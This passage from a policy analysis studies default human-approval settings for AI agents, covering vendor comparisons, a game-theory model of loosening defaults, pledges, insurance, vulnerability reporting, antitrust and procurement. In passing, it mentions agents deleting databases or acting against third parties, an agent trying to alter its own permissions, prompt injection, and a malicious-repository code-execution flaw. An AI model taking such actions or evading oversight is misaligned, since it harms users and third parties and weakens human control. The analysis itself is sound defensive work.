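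A prompt's value depends on how many prompts the user has already seen. At the refusal rates from Anthropic's tester study, the package prompt would be worth $0.85 early in a session (*d* = 0.17) and $0.25 after 50 or more prompts (*d* = 0.05), so it would stop being worth showing within one afternoon.

Extra prompts also reduce the value of the important ones. Suppose a vendor adds 50 prompts for routine edits before the database deletion prompt. Reading them takes $25 worth of time. At the early refusal rate, they prevent about $0.43 of expected loss, and they lower the value of the deletion prompt from $8.50 to $2.50. Even if the true drop is smaller, the reading time alone is reason enough to leave the edit prompts out. A minimum should therefore be short, and a vendor who wants to add an item should have to show that it is worth the attention it takes from the others.

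An automated reviewer lowers the value of an approval prompt because it blocks many harmful actions before a person sees them. If it stops 89%, as auto mode did in the tester study, *p* for the deletion falls to 0.000011 and the expected loss to $5.50. A prompt is then worth $0.50 only if the person catches at least one in eleven of the harmful actions that the reviewer missed. Testers caught six of 116, or about one in nineteen, which is too few. A prompt that caught 30% would be worth $1.65. Adding human approval to a good reviewer is therefore justified only if the prompt is clear, so a minimum should specify the prompt's content as well as its timing. The prompt should state the exact target and the consequence in plain words, such as "permanently delete the customer database; no backup exists".

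The vendor cannot know *L* for each customer, so it has to set the default from the loss an action of that type could plausibly cause, and let operators with less at stake turn the prompt off. The loss should also include harm to other people. When the gym-booking agent removed a stranger from a waiting list, its user lost nothing. Users who chose prompts only for their own benefit would not require approval for such actions, which is a reason for the vendor to require it by default.

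### The features around the prompts

Four prompts alone would not fully satisfy the secure-by-default doctrine, because it also covers what happens when a customer changes the default settings. Its requirements translate into seven features, each of which an outsider could check.

| Feature | Test |
|---|---|
| Loosening page | For each permissive mode, the documentation names the harm that the default would have prevented |
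| Persistent indicator | The screen shows the mode for as long as it is looser than the default |
| Expiry and reset | A permissive mode ends with the session or after a fixed time, and one command restores the default |
| Administrator locks | An operator can remove a mode so that its staff cannot select it |
| No charge for safer modes | Choosing a stricter mode never raises the bill |
| Published figures | The vendor regularly reports the share of sessions in each mode and the share of prompts that users refuse |
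| Notice of changes | The product tells users when a release changes the default, and it keeps any setting they chose themselves |

Expiry has the weakest basis in the texts. In the 2023 guide, CISA and its partners recommend repeated alerts in unsafe states, but not that unsafe settings expire. They also recommend that configuration tools show what has changed from the original baseline, which is part of what a reset button would need. The 2026 guidance comes closer, since ASD and its partners recommend expiry timers when an agent passes its authority to another agent. Applying the same idea to modes is an inference, but it would be easy to build and would help people who loosen a setting for one job and then forget about it.

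### Four products against the specification

The comparison below relies on the vendors' documentation, and the products may behave differently when tested.

#### Claude Code and Codex

As of 24 November 2026, Claude Code's auto mode covers most of the actions in the classification. Anthropic says its automated reviewer blocks actions by default that include production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage, irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, and sending sensitive data to outside addresses. The reviewer also blocks keystrokes Claude sends to Claude Code's own interface, because it treats them as an attempt by Claude to change its own permissions or oversight.

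However, the default does not require a person to approve any of these actions first. The reviewer blocks the action and gives Claude the reason, and the user sees a notification and can approve a retry. If the reviewer misses the danger, or decides that the user has already consented, the action runs without a prompt. In the online shop, the instruction to put the fix on the live site might well count as consent.

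Claude Code could come close to the minimum with few changes, because users can already write "ask" rules that force an approval prompt even in auto mode. Anthropic could ship the product with some of these rules enabled by default. The rules could still miss some commands, because a rule for a shell command matches the command as written and the agent might write it differently.

Codex relies more on its sandbox. In the standard setting that OpenAI described on 7 June 2026, Codex asks before taking actions that cross the sandbox boundary. These include deployments, uploads and most messages, so Codex meets the minimum for them, though it also asks about harmless downloads. It does not ask before deleting a file inside the working folder, and version control can restore that file only if the user had saved a version of it. The folder that holds Codex's own project settings is read-only to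 the agent, as the last row of the classification requires.

The two products compare as follows on the other features:

| Feature | Claude Code, 24 November 2026 | Codex, 7 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loosening page | Warns that bypass mode gives no protection against prompt injection or unintended actions | Labels full access an elevated risk and advises against it |
| Persistent indicator | Status bar shows the mode | None described |
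| Expiry and reset | A mode chosen at launch lasts one session; a saved default does not expire | Same |
| Administrator locks | Can remove auto and bypass modes | Can restrict who or what reviews approvals |
| No charge for safer modes | Manual approval adds no charge; some accounts pay for the automated reviewer | Manual approval adds no charge; the automated reviewer adds to usage |
| Published figures | Occasional, in announcements | None described |
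| Notice of changes | One-time notice when the default first starts a session in auto mode | None described |

Claude Code does better on paper, but it handles bypass mode poorly in one respect. The first time someone starts an interactive session with that mode enabled, a dialog asks them to accept responsibility for whatever the agent does without permission checks. According to Anthropic, the program saves the answer and skips the dialog in later sessions. The status bar still names the mode, but the explanation of the risk does not return unless the user edits a settings file. Adding an expiry date to the saved answer would be an easy improvement. The dialog also makes it easier to shift blame to users, which the agencies criticised in 2023.

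#### OpenAI's Dots

Dots are OpenAI's personal agents for consumers and offices. They keep working between conversations, each on its own computer, through apps the user connects. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (29 September 2026) describes rules for when a dot may act, "Custom Rules" for users' own preferences, and a separate check before a dot acts. As of 4 December, OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says users choose what their dot can do on its own and can pause it at any time.

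Dots meet the minimum most clearly on spending. Steele (2026) reported on 13 November, in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, that users review the items, see the total, select a card and approve the purchase with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The wallet also replaces the card details with a payment token. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that the check applies to every purchase. The prompt is strong because the user sees the price before approving and the agent cannot supply the user's face or fingerprint. At launch, the wallet was available only to US Pro subscribers, and OpenAI expects users to delegate more of the process over time. A minimum default would allow this, provided each new account still started with the check on.

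For apps connected to ChatGPT generally, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* set out four levels as of 1 September 2026: ChatGPT can always ask, read without asking, take low-risk actions without asking, or take all supported actions without asking. The standard account-wide menu omits the last level, though users may be able to select it for an individual app or connected account. OpenAI also withholds the "Always allow" button for actions that need additional safety review, and an account with its own setting can return to the inherited one. These are good features, but the article does not specify which level a new account starts on, which a tester would need to know first.

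In eligible Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces, administrators had a preview period in which they could enable Dots, OpenAI's agents, for chosen roles. The preview gave organisations time to prepare, but from 18 November OpenAI made the agents available by default, so staff could use them unless an administrator opted out.

#### Mistral Work

Mistral AI, a French developer, had the strictest stated default of the four. According to its *Safety and approvals*, as of 23 June 2026, Mistral's office agent, Work, stops for approval before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system. This rule goes well beyond the minimum by covering every message and deletion in a connected tool, as well as changes that a user could easily undo, such as correcting a typo in a shared document. By the calculation above, many of these prompts would do more harm than good and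 make people less attentive to the rest. The rule has one practical advantage, because a tester can check it without judging what is reversible.

#### Who may loosen the setting

Some products let someone other than the vendor or the user choose the approval setting. One member of an organisation can build an OpenAI workspace agent for others to use. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, as of 3 June 2026, states that actions that write data require human approval by default, but that the agent's author can configure this. A colleague who uses the agent may therefore get a looser setting than OpenAI's default without having chosen it. The product should show the indicator and the explanation of risk to that colleague as well as the author.

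xAI uses the opposite arrangement for Grok Bot. As of August 2026, xAI's *Use Grok Bot* explains that team administrators can set rules which members cannot edit or delete, and that members' own rules can only make the agent's behaviour stricter. If one rule says to ask and another says to allow, xAI makes the request to ask prevail. A vendor could ship the four prompts as rules of this kind, which only an administrator, or the account holder at home, could remove.

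### When nobody can answer

Many agents run overnight, on a schedule or inside an automated pipeline, when nobody is there to answer a prompt. The calculation above compares asking with allowing, but here the agent can only refuse or allow. Refusing is better when *p* × *L* exceeds the value of doing the action immediately. For the database deletion, *p* × *L* is $50, so the agent should leave it for a person unless deleting the database tonight rather than tomorrow is worth more than $50.

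The fail-safe rule for unattended runs is therefore to refuse any listed action that the operator has not approved in advance. Claude Code does this for actions that would need approval in Manual mode. As of 24 November 2026, its non-interactive runs start in that mode by default, and it denies those actions unless a rule or other approval mechanism permits them. Codex offers a read-only combination of settings for automated pipelines, under which the agent never asks for approval and cannot edit anything.

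Sometimes the user has only stepped away from the desk. If Claude tries to delete an important folder in auto or bypass mode, the terminal shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown and refuses the deletion if the user doesn't answer. After three unanswered prompts, the program refuses further deletions of this kind without asking, until the user sends another message. This is a good model for the other items on the list, because the agent can continue with safe work while the user is away.

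Refusing an action can also cause problems. A job that stops halfway may leave a system in a worse state than one that never started, and operators whose jobs keep failing will be tempted to switch off all the checks. The minimum should therefore give them something better than a bypass mode. Operators could approve specific actions beforehand, such as "delete files in this temporary folder", and the agent could hold everything else in a queue for the morning. The queue should be short for the same reason that the list of prompts should be.

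An operator should have to confine an agent before letting it run unattended with permission to do anything. Anthropic says that fully unattended runs in bypass mode require a container, a virtual machine or its own sandbox software. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code refuses to start bypass mode with full administrator rights unless it recognises a sandbox, but an ordinary user account can start it without one. A minimum default could require the product to check for a sandbox in every case and refuse to start bypass mode if it finds none.

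### Open-source agents

Anyone can remove the prompts from an open-source agent by editing its code, but a minimum approval default lets users switch them off anyway. Deleting the prompts from the code is the same choice as changing a setting, only with more effort. The minimum should apply to the version that a project's maintainers publish for people to install. Someone who removes the prompts and distributes the result has become a vendor and should meet the same test.

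Responsibility is less clear when the agent and the model come from different organisations, as in the gym case, where OpenClaw was running Anthropic's Claude. The approval setting belongs to the software that carries out the actions, so that software's publisher should be responsible for it. A model's developer can train the model to ask before it acts, but the agent's publisher can enforce an approval prompt in code.

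Some of the seven features would be difficult for a volunteer project. It may have no administrators to give locks to, and to publish figures on mode use it would have to collect data from people who may have chosen the software to avoid data collection. The four prompts, the loosening page and the indicator need neither administrators nor user data. Open code also makes the specification easier to check. The policy that Codex's automated reviewer follows is in a public repository, so outsiders can read which actions it should refuse, and they could compare versions to see whether the default had become looser.

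## Would vendors loosen defaults to win users, and can voluntary norms stop them?

Any vendor could ship four clear prompts, but keeping them is harder once a competitor drops its own and starts winning users. Zabierek and Lord (2026) argue in *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* that the software industry's incentives reward speed to market over customer safety, which leaves the burden of staying safe with the people least able to carry it. They led CISA's Secure by Design initiative until April 2025, and in that role spent years trying to change those incentives by persuasion.

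### Why a safer default can lose users

Approval prompts interrupt a developer immediately, but a developer may use a permissive agent for years before it does any damage. Suppose that answering prompts takes ten minutes of each working day, which costs $10 at $60 an hour. Suppose also that the prompts prevent a $20,000 accident that would otherwise happen once in 2,000 working days, which also averages $10 a day. The strict and permissive products then cost the same in the long run. But in a trial of 20 working days, the developer is certain to lose $200 of time with the strict product and has a 99% chance of seeing no accident with the permissive one. Recommendations based on such trials will favour the permissive product.

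Even a well-informed buyer may prefer a permissive product if other people bear some of the damage. If the agent leaks the online shop's customer data and the customers bear half of the $20,000 loss, accidents with the permissive product cost the shop an average of $5 a day, while approval prompts would cost it $10 a day. The vendor bears even less of the loss unless customers leave or sue.

### A game between two vendors

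Suppose two vendors, A and B, each choose a strict or a loose approval default. The payoffs below are profits, with A's listed first. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

| | B is strict | B is loose |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 10, 10 | 5, 14 |
| **A is loose** | 14, 5 | 7, 7 |

If B is strict, A earns 14 by loosening and 10 by staying strict. If B is loose, A earns 7 by loosening and 5 by staying strict. Loosening is therefore A's best choice whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both loosen and earn 7 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had stayed strict. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Exchanging promises to stay strict would not help, because each vendor would profit from breaking its promise.

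Now suppose that buyers leave a vendor whose agent causes a well-publicised accident, and that this cuts the payoff for loosening alone from 14 to 9. If B is strict, A now does better by staying strict (10) than by loosening (9). It is therefore stable for both to be strict, because neither vendor gains by changing alone. It is also stable for both to be loose, because a vendor that tightens alone still drops from 7 to 5. Which outcome occurs depends on what each vendor expects the other to do, so a credible norm could be enough to keep both strict.

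The payoffs also determine how credible the norm must be. Let *q* be A's estimate of the probability that B stays strict. Staying strict earns A 10*q* + 5(1 − *q*) on average, and loosening earns 9*q* + 7(1 − *q*), so staying strict is better only if *q* is above two-thirds. The norm is harder to sustain with more vendors. With five vendors, if one loose product is enough to draw users away from the rest, each vendor must be more than two-thirds sure that all four others will stay strict. If the others decide independently and are equally likely to stay strict, each must have about a 90% chance of doing so.

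In this version, buyers punish a vendor for being loose only if the other vendor is strict. If they punished accidents as severely when every product was loose, the payoff for both being loose would be 2 instead of 7, and staying strict would be the best choice in every case. But buyers probably wouldn't do that without a stricter product to switch to.

Vendors compete again with every release, which can also keep their defaults strict even without a penalty. Suppose each vendor would respond to a rival's looser defaults by permanently loosening its own. A vendor would then earn 10 every period by staying strict, or 14 once and 7 every period after by loosening first. Staying strict is more profitable in the long run if the vendor values a dollar of profit next period at more than four-sevenths of a dollar now. Most companies are that patient, but the argument fails if the users who leave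 in the first period never come back.

A short list of required approvals is easier to maintain under competition and also takes less of users' attention. Under the original payoffs, buyers would have to impose a penalty of more than 4 to deter a single vendor from loosening its defaults. If the strict product asked only four rare questions, dropping them would attract fewer users. If dropping them raised a vendor's payoff from 10 to 11, a penalty slightly above 1 would be enough.

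### What vendors have said about their reasons

Anysphere's Cursor, a popular code editor with AI features, is one of the clearest cases of a vendor switching off a consent prompt. Anysphere built it from Microsoft's VS Code, which has a feature called Workspace Trust that prevents code in a newly opened project from running automatically until the user agrees to trust the folder. Microsoft turns this feature on by default, but Anysphere shipped Cursor with it off. Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* (2025) showed that a malicious project could therefore run code as soon as a developer opened its folder. Developers' laptops often hold keys to cloud services, so the attacker could then reach much more than one machine.

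According to Help Net Security's *Default Cursor setting can be exploited to run malicious code* (2025), Anysphere said it leaves Workspace Trust off by default because the setting disables AI and other Cursor features. The article notes that these features may be the main reason people choose Cursor over VS Code. The company promised guidance on how to turn the protection on, but did not mention changing the default. Imperva's *Cursor’s Magic Comes with a Catch* traces the issue to a public report in November 2023, to which a maintainer replied that users could enable the setting themselves. Workspace Trust governs the editor rather than the agent's own actions, so it is similar to an approval default but not an exact example of one.

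Anthropic has openly cited friction as a reason for changing Claude Code. In March 2026, it described the original default as safe and "purposefully conservative", but said users could not start a large task and walk away. It released auto mode as a preview that month and made it generally available on 10 July. In August, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default and said it had designed the mode to balance users' desire not to be interrupted against the need to avoid harmful actions.

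Users were already loosening approval settings themselves. By June 2026, 62% had used bypass mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command, and the share who had written their own permissive rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing checks altogether. Even without competitors, a vendor may reasonably fear that a strict default will lead customers to turn off protection entirely.

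In an older case outside AI, the industrial-controls maker that Peterson described withdrew a forced password change after large customers complained. None of these three companies gave a competitor's looser product as its reason. Anthropic did compare Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex, but on safety, publishing a lower rate of successful prompt injection for Claude Code. Public statements are weak evidence of motive, since a company that loosened a default to catch up with a rival would have little reason to admit it. Still, they support friction as a motive much more strongly than competition.

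Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* suggests that users don't always ignore harm to others. It quotes Kai, an engineer at a customer company, who uses auto mode for all his own coding. But when Claude Code reviews a colleague's proposed change on his behalf, he switches out of auto mode and checks each review himself. Other teams can complain to Kai if he gets it wrong, but a stranger on a gym's waiting list has no such influence over the person whose agent removes them.

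### Vendors that tightened a default

Vendors also tighten defaults. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* links to announcements that Snowflake, a data-storage company, would block logins that rely on a password alone by November 2025, and that Microsoft wanted business customers to enable multi-factor authentication by October 2024. Amazon Web Services was also extending its own multi-factor requirement. Snowflake acted after criminals used stolen passwords in 2024 to enter customer accounts that lacked a second login step. This resembles the second version of the game, in which a damaging incident makes strictness the better business choice.

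These companies had an advantage because a business cannot quickly move its databases elsewhere, so it will probably put up with a new login step. Makers of coding agents may lack that advantage, since a developer can try a different agent within minutes.

Cursor has tightened its product too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* reports that researchers at Manifold found that a project's setup command ran before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In July 2026, within three days of the report, Cursor's maker, Anysphere, changed the command to run only after the user agrees. Anysphere had fixed a similar flaw in 2025, but five months later it released the new feature with the same weakness. A vendor that tightens a default may later loosen it by accident, which is a reason to test every release.

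Even Claude Code's change tightened some things. In auto mode, the program sets aside users' own rules that are broad enough to let the agent run almost any code. Anthropic also designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, so users who want to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Users who had loosened the old default therefore gained some protection, though those who had read every prompt carefully may have lost some.

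### Do defaults loosen because the technology improves?

Vendors may also be asking users for approval less often because their models, reviewers and sandboxes have become good enough to replace the prompts. If so, they should loosen a default only for actions where tests have shown that the replacement works.

Claude Code mostly fits this description, since Anthropic tested auto mode before making it the default. If the classifier blocks an action three times in a row or 20 times in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. Prompt injection very rarely succeeds even in bypass mode, which suggests that the models themselves have become more resistant to it. The description fits less well for major changes to live systems, which Anthropic still advises users to review themselves.

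Cursor fits much less well. When Anysphere responded to Oasis, it pointed to the features that Workspace Trust would disable, not to a better protection that made Workspace Trust unnecessary.

The two explanations can both be true, since impatient users give vendors a reason to look for a substitute and technical progress makes one possible, but they have different policy implications. If an automated reviewer stops more harm than the routine prompt it replaces, there is no dilemma for a norm to solve. The dilemma remains for high-impact actions, where the substitute has not been shown to be better than a clear prompt. Codex, which still sent approval requests to the user by default in June 2026, could provide a test. If OpenAI changed that default soon after losing users to Claude Code, and without new safety results, competition would be the better explanation.

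### The Secure by Design pledge

CISA's main attempt to create a voluntary norm began in May 2024 with 68 companies. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* has seven goals:

1. increase the use of multi-factor authentication;
2. reduce default passwords;
3. reduce whole classes of vulnerability;
4. get more customers to install security patches;
5. publish a policy for people who report vulnerabilities;
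6. publish complete and timely vulnerability records;
7. give customers the means to find evidence of intrusions.

Signers of the pledge promise a good-faith effort to work towards its goals over the following year and should publish any measurable progress. The pledge is not legally binding, and CISA neither enforces nor verifies it. The pledge covers only business software, not products that people install at home, and none of its goals mentions agents or approval prompts. The first goal is the closest model for an approval default, for the same reason as the 2023 guide's advice on multi-factor authentication.

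The number of signers grew quickly. The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress* reported 248 after six months, and Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025) reported about 300 by April 2025. Later counts are hard to reconcile. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* listed 267 companies as of September 2025, while Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026), a security firm's blog post, gave 367 for July 2026. The September list included Microsoft and GitHub, which sell coding agents, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Anysphere.

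Far fewer companies reported results. At six months, Cable, who helped lead the effort at CISA, knew of about 15 reports that showed concrete progress, which he said exceeded expectations. In June 2025, a month after the first signers' deadline, CISA's page linked to reports from ten companies. That is under 4% of the companies on the September list, though some had joined too recently to owe a report and others may have published reports that CISA did not link to. Sophos, for example, reported in July 2025 that it had made progress on all seven goals but had not fully achieved all of them.

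Some reported changes were substantial. Cable cited Microsoft's wider use of multi-factor authentication and Fortinet's new requirement that customers receive security updates automatically. In The Record's *These major software firms took CISA’s secure-by-design pledge*, other signers described significant improvements. But nobody compared signers with similar companies that had not signed, and CISA welcomed companies that already met the goals. The pledge may have sped up work that was already planned. Cable himself described its value as helping companies make incremental improvements faster.

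CISA chose not to remove from the pledge companies that did nothing. Cable reasoned that customers would be able to see their silence, and he wanted an independent civil-society organisation to assess progress so that CISA would not have to judge a pledge it had organised. But a missing report is informative only if most signers publish one, and well over 200 have no linked report. In the game, a vendor could not use the pledge to become two-thirds sure that its rivals would cooperate.

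The programme then lost its leaders and much of its support. TechCentral.ie's *CISA’s Secure by Design initiative in limbo after key leaders resign* (2025) notes that companies had been urging CISA to scale back the campaign. The agency's acting head said in The Record's *Two top cyber officials resign from CISA* that its approaches to Secure by Design were evolving but its commitment to the principles remained steadfast. Geller (2026), in *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*, described CISA as still recovering from major workforce cuts as it set out its plans for the next four years. The pledge's signer list and goals still exist, and Bright Defense recommends that buyers use them to draw up questions for vendors. It adds that the pledge has no common audit format, so signers can measure progress differently.

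Part of the pressure on companies came from outside the pledge. In 2023, the law firm Wiley wrote in *The US Government is Working Globally to Shift Cyber Duties* that the agencies' voluntary guide was likely to feature in calls for new regulation. The more likely a rule seems, the more reason a company has to adopt the norm early. In *Building a Secure by Design Ecosystem*, written when she was CISA's director, Easterly put more weight on demand, arguing that software will not become safer until the public and buyers insist on it.

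Zabierek and Lord's new institute intends to measure the state of software security, which could provide the independent view that Cable wanted. It could also give an approval norm the independent checking that the pledge lacked. For example, signers could promise to ship agents that ask for consent by default before the four high-impact actions, and an outside tester could install each new release and publish whether it asked.

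### Industry standards, certification and insurance

Several private bodies have written guidance for agents. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, issued a top-ten list for agentic applications in December 2025, after an earlier one for language-model applications. The Coalition for Secure AI, whose founding members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, published principles for secure-by-design agents in July 2025. That same year, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents that it links to insurance cover. These documents differ in how much they specify about approval.

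| Tool | What it specifies about approval | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Secure by Design pledge | Nothing | Business software as shipped |
| OWASP's lists | Human approval of high-impact actions, as one of several protections | Applications, whoever builds or configures them |
| Coalition for Secure AI's principles | Human governance and accountability, without a list of actions | The design of agent systems |
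| AIUC-1 | Controls on unsafe tool use and human review of high-risk output, without a shared list of default prompts | The system that a company submits for certification |

OWASP comes closest to specifying approvals. In its earlier list, it treats "excessive agency" as a weakness and recommends that a person approve high-impact actions before they happen. ASD and its partners gave nearly the same advice in May 2026. Both leave vendors free to ship the approval feature switched off. OWASP has since introduced a maturity framework for agentic security, and Mascellino directs readers to it. Such frameworks usually grade how an organisation manages its systems, so they are poorly suited to setting a rule about what a product does on first launch.

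The Coalition for Secure AI could do more, because the vendors that compete on defaults already belong to it. Its three principles are that agents should be human-governed and accountable, bounded and resilient, and transparent and verifiable. A vendor could satisfy these with approval prompts, a sandbox or an automated reviewer. The principles are useful as a common vocabulary, but they are too general for an outsider to conclude that a product violates them.

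Certification could make a norm credible, since competitors could rely on an auditor's inspection of the product. But if a vendor or operator submits a system configured for the audit, the certificate shows only that the product *can* be safe, and a customer who installs it with standard settings may get something different. A certification scheme for defaults would need to test an installation with no settings changed, and repeat the test whenever the vendor changed the default. An annual audit could easily miss such a change, since Claude Code's default changed within five months of auto mode's first appearance.

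After a wave of ransomware losses around 2020, many cyber insurers began to require multi-factor authentication, and businesses that had ignored years of advice adopted it to keep their coverage. Insurers could likewise require that an agent ask for approval before making a payment or deleting records.

An insurance discount alone would offset the cost of approval prompts only if there were few of them. If each of ten developers spends ten minutes a day on prompts, the team loses about $22,000 worth of time over a year of 220 working days. Few insurers could offer a discount that large. If each developer instead sees two prompts a week, at 50 cents' worth of time per prompt, the yearly cost is about $440, which a modest discount would cover.

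But to set such a discount, insurers need to know how losses differ between approval settings, and almost nobody has published those data. Some insurers have responded to this uncertainty by withdrawing. Since January 2026, standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for much of the US market, has let insurers exclude generative AI harm from general liability policies. An operator without cover has more reason to want a safe default, but if its agent injures someone else, there may be nobody who can compensate the victim.

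### Reporting an unsafe default as a vulnerability

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of software flaw, already has a category for unsafe defaults. CWE-1188 covers products that ship with an insecure default setting that the administrator is supposed to change. A separate system, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives an identifier to each flaw in a particular product. Businesses scan their software against CVE records, so an unsafe approval default with its own record would appear on their lists of problems to fix. Vendors dislike such entries, which would give them a reason not to loosen defaults.

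Cursor's history shows the promise and the main weakness of this approach. In 2025, a flaw that let a project file start an attacker's server when a developer opened the project received a CVE identifier and a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. Oasis also described the disabled Workspace Trust setting as a vulnerability, but Anysphere responded by offering guidance on how to enable it. In 2026, Anysphere changed the product after Manifold's report, then closed the report as merely "informative" because the victim must first open a malicious project and Manifold had not shown a way around Workspace Trust. Manifold replied that the product is meant for opening other people's projects.

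Anysphere's second reason would justify almost any loose default. If a flaw counts only when it bypasses a protection, shipping a product with that protection switched off would not count as a flaw. CWE-1188 avoids this problem because it classifies the insecure default itself as a weakness.

Often, though, the company that chose an unsafe default is also the first to decide whether the choice was a mistake, because many software companies issue CVE identifiers for their own products. Easterly encouraged more companies to do so because it promotes transparency. Researchers can appeal within the CVE programme, but this takes persistence. Zabierek and Lord, in advice to NIST on its vulnerability database, argued that software makers should be accountable for the quality of CVE records. Similarly, under the pledge's sixth goal, signers should name the type of weakness in every record and promptly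 publish records for serious flaws that require customers to install a patch. An unsafe default may need only a changed setting, so a signer could argue that this goal does not apply.

The method suits some approval defaults better than others. If an agent with default settings deletes the only copy of a database without asking, anyone can reproduce the result, and a vendor that promises approval for deletions would find it hard to deny the flaw. An automated reviewer that blocks 89% of dangerous commands is harder to classify. Each miss could count as a separate vulnerability or as part of the expected error rate of a product that works as designed. A shared minimum would help because researchers could report a missing prompt without proving that the reviewer was bad overall.

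### When an agreement on defaults could raise antitrust questions

The same payoff table could describe two companies deciding whether to keep their prices high. Both earn more if neither undercuts the other, but their customers pay more. A competition authority might ask whether an agreement on approval defaults protects users or just spares vendors from competing on convenience. Vendors' profits in the table are not enough to answer this, because they exclude what users gain from a faster product or lose in an accident.

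In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn price-fixing outright, but for most product standards they weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. Good intentions are not a complete defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the association had banned competitive bidding on the ground that it would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Vendors that agreed to keep approval prompts because competition makes agents unsafe would be making a similar argument. They would have a better case if they could show that a shared minimum improves the product, for example by letting users rely on any agent to ask before it deletes a file.

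Two European cases help show which agreements between competitors are legal. In 1999, the European Commission allowed washing machine makers to agree to stop selling their least energy-efficient models, because it judged that buyers and the environment would benefit. In 2021, it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal requirement, though they had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the agreement. An agreement that no vendor will ask for fewer than four approvals resembles the washing machine agreement. It would resemble the carmakers' agreement if the vendors also agreed not to ask for more than four, or not to advertise a safer product.

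Other details could cause trouble even if the minimum is sound. Vendors should not use the discussions to exchange release dates or agree on what to charge for an automated reviewer. A rule that only large companies can meet, such as a requirement to run an expensive second model, could shut out open-source projects. A joint refusal to deal with companies that ship looser products would be riskier still, because the members would be using their combined power to punish a rival.

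Open standard-setting reduces these risks. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a standard normally raises no concern if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply and everyone can obtain the standard on fair terms. US law gives some protection, including a limit on damages, to qualifying standards organisations but not to the companies that take part. OpenSSF (2026), an open-source security foundation, could host such work. It is expanding its AI resources and has public working groups and a published antitrust policy. Government involvement can also help, although it does not by itself make an agreement lawful. CISA, for example, held monthly meetings where pledge signers described their progress to around 150 people, under a rule against attributing remarks.

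Companies can still manipulate an open standards process to block competitors. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit for electrical wiring packed a standards meeting with new members to vote down a plastic alternative. The Supreme Court refused to exempt them from antitrust law. Similarly, a vendor that sells automated reviewers could try to remove human approval prompts from a standard, or a vendor with strong sandboxes could try to make its own design mandatory. This is harder when a standard specifies results, such as "no permanent deletion without consent", rather than a technology.

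Keeping a standard voluntary makes it legally safer, but also lets any vendor abandon it when a rival gains ground. Vendors can reduce this risk without promising each other anything. Each can decide alone to adopt a public standard, while an independent tester checks every release and publishes the result the same day. Buyers and rivals will then know immediately if a vendor removes an approval prompt. This makes each vendor more confident in the others and gives buyers a reason to act before the first accident.

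## Can buyers set the minimum through procurement?

An outside tester can tell buyers that a vendor has removed an approval prompt. A large buyer, such as a government or a big company, can also make certain approvals a condition of purchase. If the vendor then finds one configuration cheaper to maintain than two, every other customer gets the stricter default as well.

US agencies once influenced the design of office computers through their purchasing. In 1993, President Clinton ordered them to buy computers that met the new Energy Star standard, which called for a low-power sleep mode. Manufacturers soon included the mode in most of the computers they sold. Making a separate line for the government would probably have cost them more.

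### One product or two

Suppose a government contract worth $5 million a year to a vendor requires its agent to ship with certain approval prompts. The vendor can give the prompts to every customer and lose some who dislike them, or it can maintain a separate edition for the government.

| What the buyer requires | Yearly loss if every customer gets it | Yearly cost of a separate edition | Cheaper choice |
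|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt before every command | $3 million | $200,000 | Separate edition |
| Prompts before four high-impact actions | $100,000 | $200,000 | One strict product |
| The same four prompts, controlled by one line in a settings file | $100,000 | $10,000 | Separate edition |

The last row is probably the most realistic for agents. A sleep mode needed new hardware, but an approval default is only a value in a file, and vendors already vary it by customer. For example, Anthropic starts Claude Code in Manual mode for organisations with its health-privacy configuration. A vendor can therefore sell a strict edition to the government and keep a loose default for consumers, in which case the purchasing rule protects only government staff.

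Separate government editions are common in business software. GitLab, which hosts code, and Atlassian, which makes project-management tools, each publish a configuration guide for their government edition. MuleSoft, whose software connects business systems, lists mandatory two-factor login for all users among the secure defaults of its Government Cloud. Vendors have other reasons for making these editions, such as keeping government data separate, and the ordinary versions may be just as strict. But once a separate edition exists, a vendor can give it a different approval default with very little extra work.

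Buyers can act together to make selling a single product more attractive to the vendor than selling separate editions. In the 2023 guide, CISA and its partners advise IT leaders to coordinate their requests with industry peers, so that manufacturers know which security work to do first. If customers who bring in half of the vendor's revenue require the four prompts, the loss from giving the prompts to everyone falls to about $50,000, because those customers will no longer leave over them. But if a separate edition costs $10,000, those customers would have to bring in more than nine-tenths of revenue for the single product to cost the vendor less.

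Procurement spreads features more reliably than it spreads defaults. It takes work to design a prompt that names the exact target and consequence of an action, or a log of every approval. Once a large contract has paid for that work, the vendor can offer the feature to every customer at almost no extra cost, though it may be switched off by default.

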